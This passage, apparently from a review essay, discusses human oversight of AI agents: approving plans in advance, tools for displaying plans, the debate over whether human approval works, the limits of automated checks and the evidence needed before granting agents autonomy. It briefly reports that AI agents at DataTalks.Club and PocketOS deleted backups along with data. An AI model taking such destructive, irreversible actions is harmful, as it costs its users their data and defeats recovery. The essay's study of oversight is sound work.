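This example also shows a limit of approving a plan in advance. Osprey writes the plan before it looks up any data, so the plan can include a step to find the range of gaps, but not the range itself. A faulty reading in the archive would not change the plan. The numbers appear later, in the program that moves the magnets. Osprey can pause for another review before it runs that program, and the accelerator has automatic limits on what the agent may change. Reviewers can better spot a missing step, such as the wait after each movement, when they review the plan, and a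 wrong number when they review the program.

Long plans can also be hard to read in a text window, a problem that *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) addresses. The software displays each step as a card in a web browser, labels it by type and lets the user edit, move or delete it. In one of three demonstrations, an agent planned to train an image-recognition model. The user added instructions to save the model regularly and make full use of the processor, and the agent followed them.

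Neither paper measured how many errors people caught. Hellert and colleagues report that one complicated job succeeded, and Zhuang and colleagues describe their demonstrations as illustrations, not as a formal user study. Both systems make it easier to correct a plan once someone has noticed a problem, but it is unknown whether they help people notice problems. An experiment could show the same 40 plans, ten of them with errors, to one group as cards and to another as plain text. It would also have to count objections to correct plans, because a group that rejected every plan would catch all ten faulty ones.

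### How much to rely on human approval

Few people want a human to approve every action an agent takes, since nobody could keep up. People disagree about how much protection the remaining approvals give and whether the effort would be better spent elsewhere.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people must judge an agent's actions while it is working. Agents are useful because they can handle tasks without fixed instructions, so developers cannot list and test everything an agent might do. They accept that people currently review agents' work badly. Reviewers who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues propose fewer and better-chosen approvals, breaks, planted errors and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They would also stop rewarding reviewers for speed.

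The opposing view is that people themselves are the weakness, and that better conditions will not change this. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers the human approval model broken because "humans are not terribly consistent". DORA's case for automated tests and small, easily reversed changes is consistent with this view. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues went further, arguing that nobody would need to look at the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests.

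In reply to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine only returns results to read, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They accept that clearer explanations help, but say that explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer. They do not expect better-behaved agents to make oversight unnecessary, partly because different users want different things.

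These arguments are reasonable, but the evidence for the remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and studies of tasks such as writing essays. The paper reports no experiment in which breaks or planted errors helped people catch more faults in agents' plans. If approving plans wears people down, that is also a reason to ask for fewer approvals, which the supporters of automation want too.

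Automated checks also miss things, because they compare the work with what somebody has already specified. The language school could not write a test for whether "inactive" should include people who use the app until someone had thought about it. Sun and colleagues tested whether AI models could point out such decisions for a person to check. They used 100 real coding sessions in which the developer later objected to something the agent had done, and hid the objection from the models. None of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure of finding the decision and the evidence for it. Newer models may do better, but a person who looked only at what these models flagged would have missed many of the decisions that mattered to the developer.

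An approver can rely on recovery only if it is possible and someone has tested it. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, an AI agent deleted the backups along with the data, and both were lucky to get the data back.

The case for automated checks and small batches is stronger for steps that a company can reliably undo, because mistakes do little harm and reviewers can save their attention for other work. A person should still approve irreversible steps, after software has checked the facts. That approval should never be the only protection, because careful professionals often miss errors in front of them.

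Zhu and Cai suggest giving agents more freedom only where there is evidence that people can detect failures and recover from them. Following this advice takes more evidence than a company might expect. An agent that has disabled accounts correctly 20 times in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent. The company would need about 300 runs without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 percent, and those runs would have to be similar to the jobs the agent will do next.
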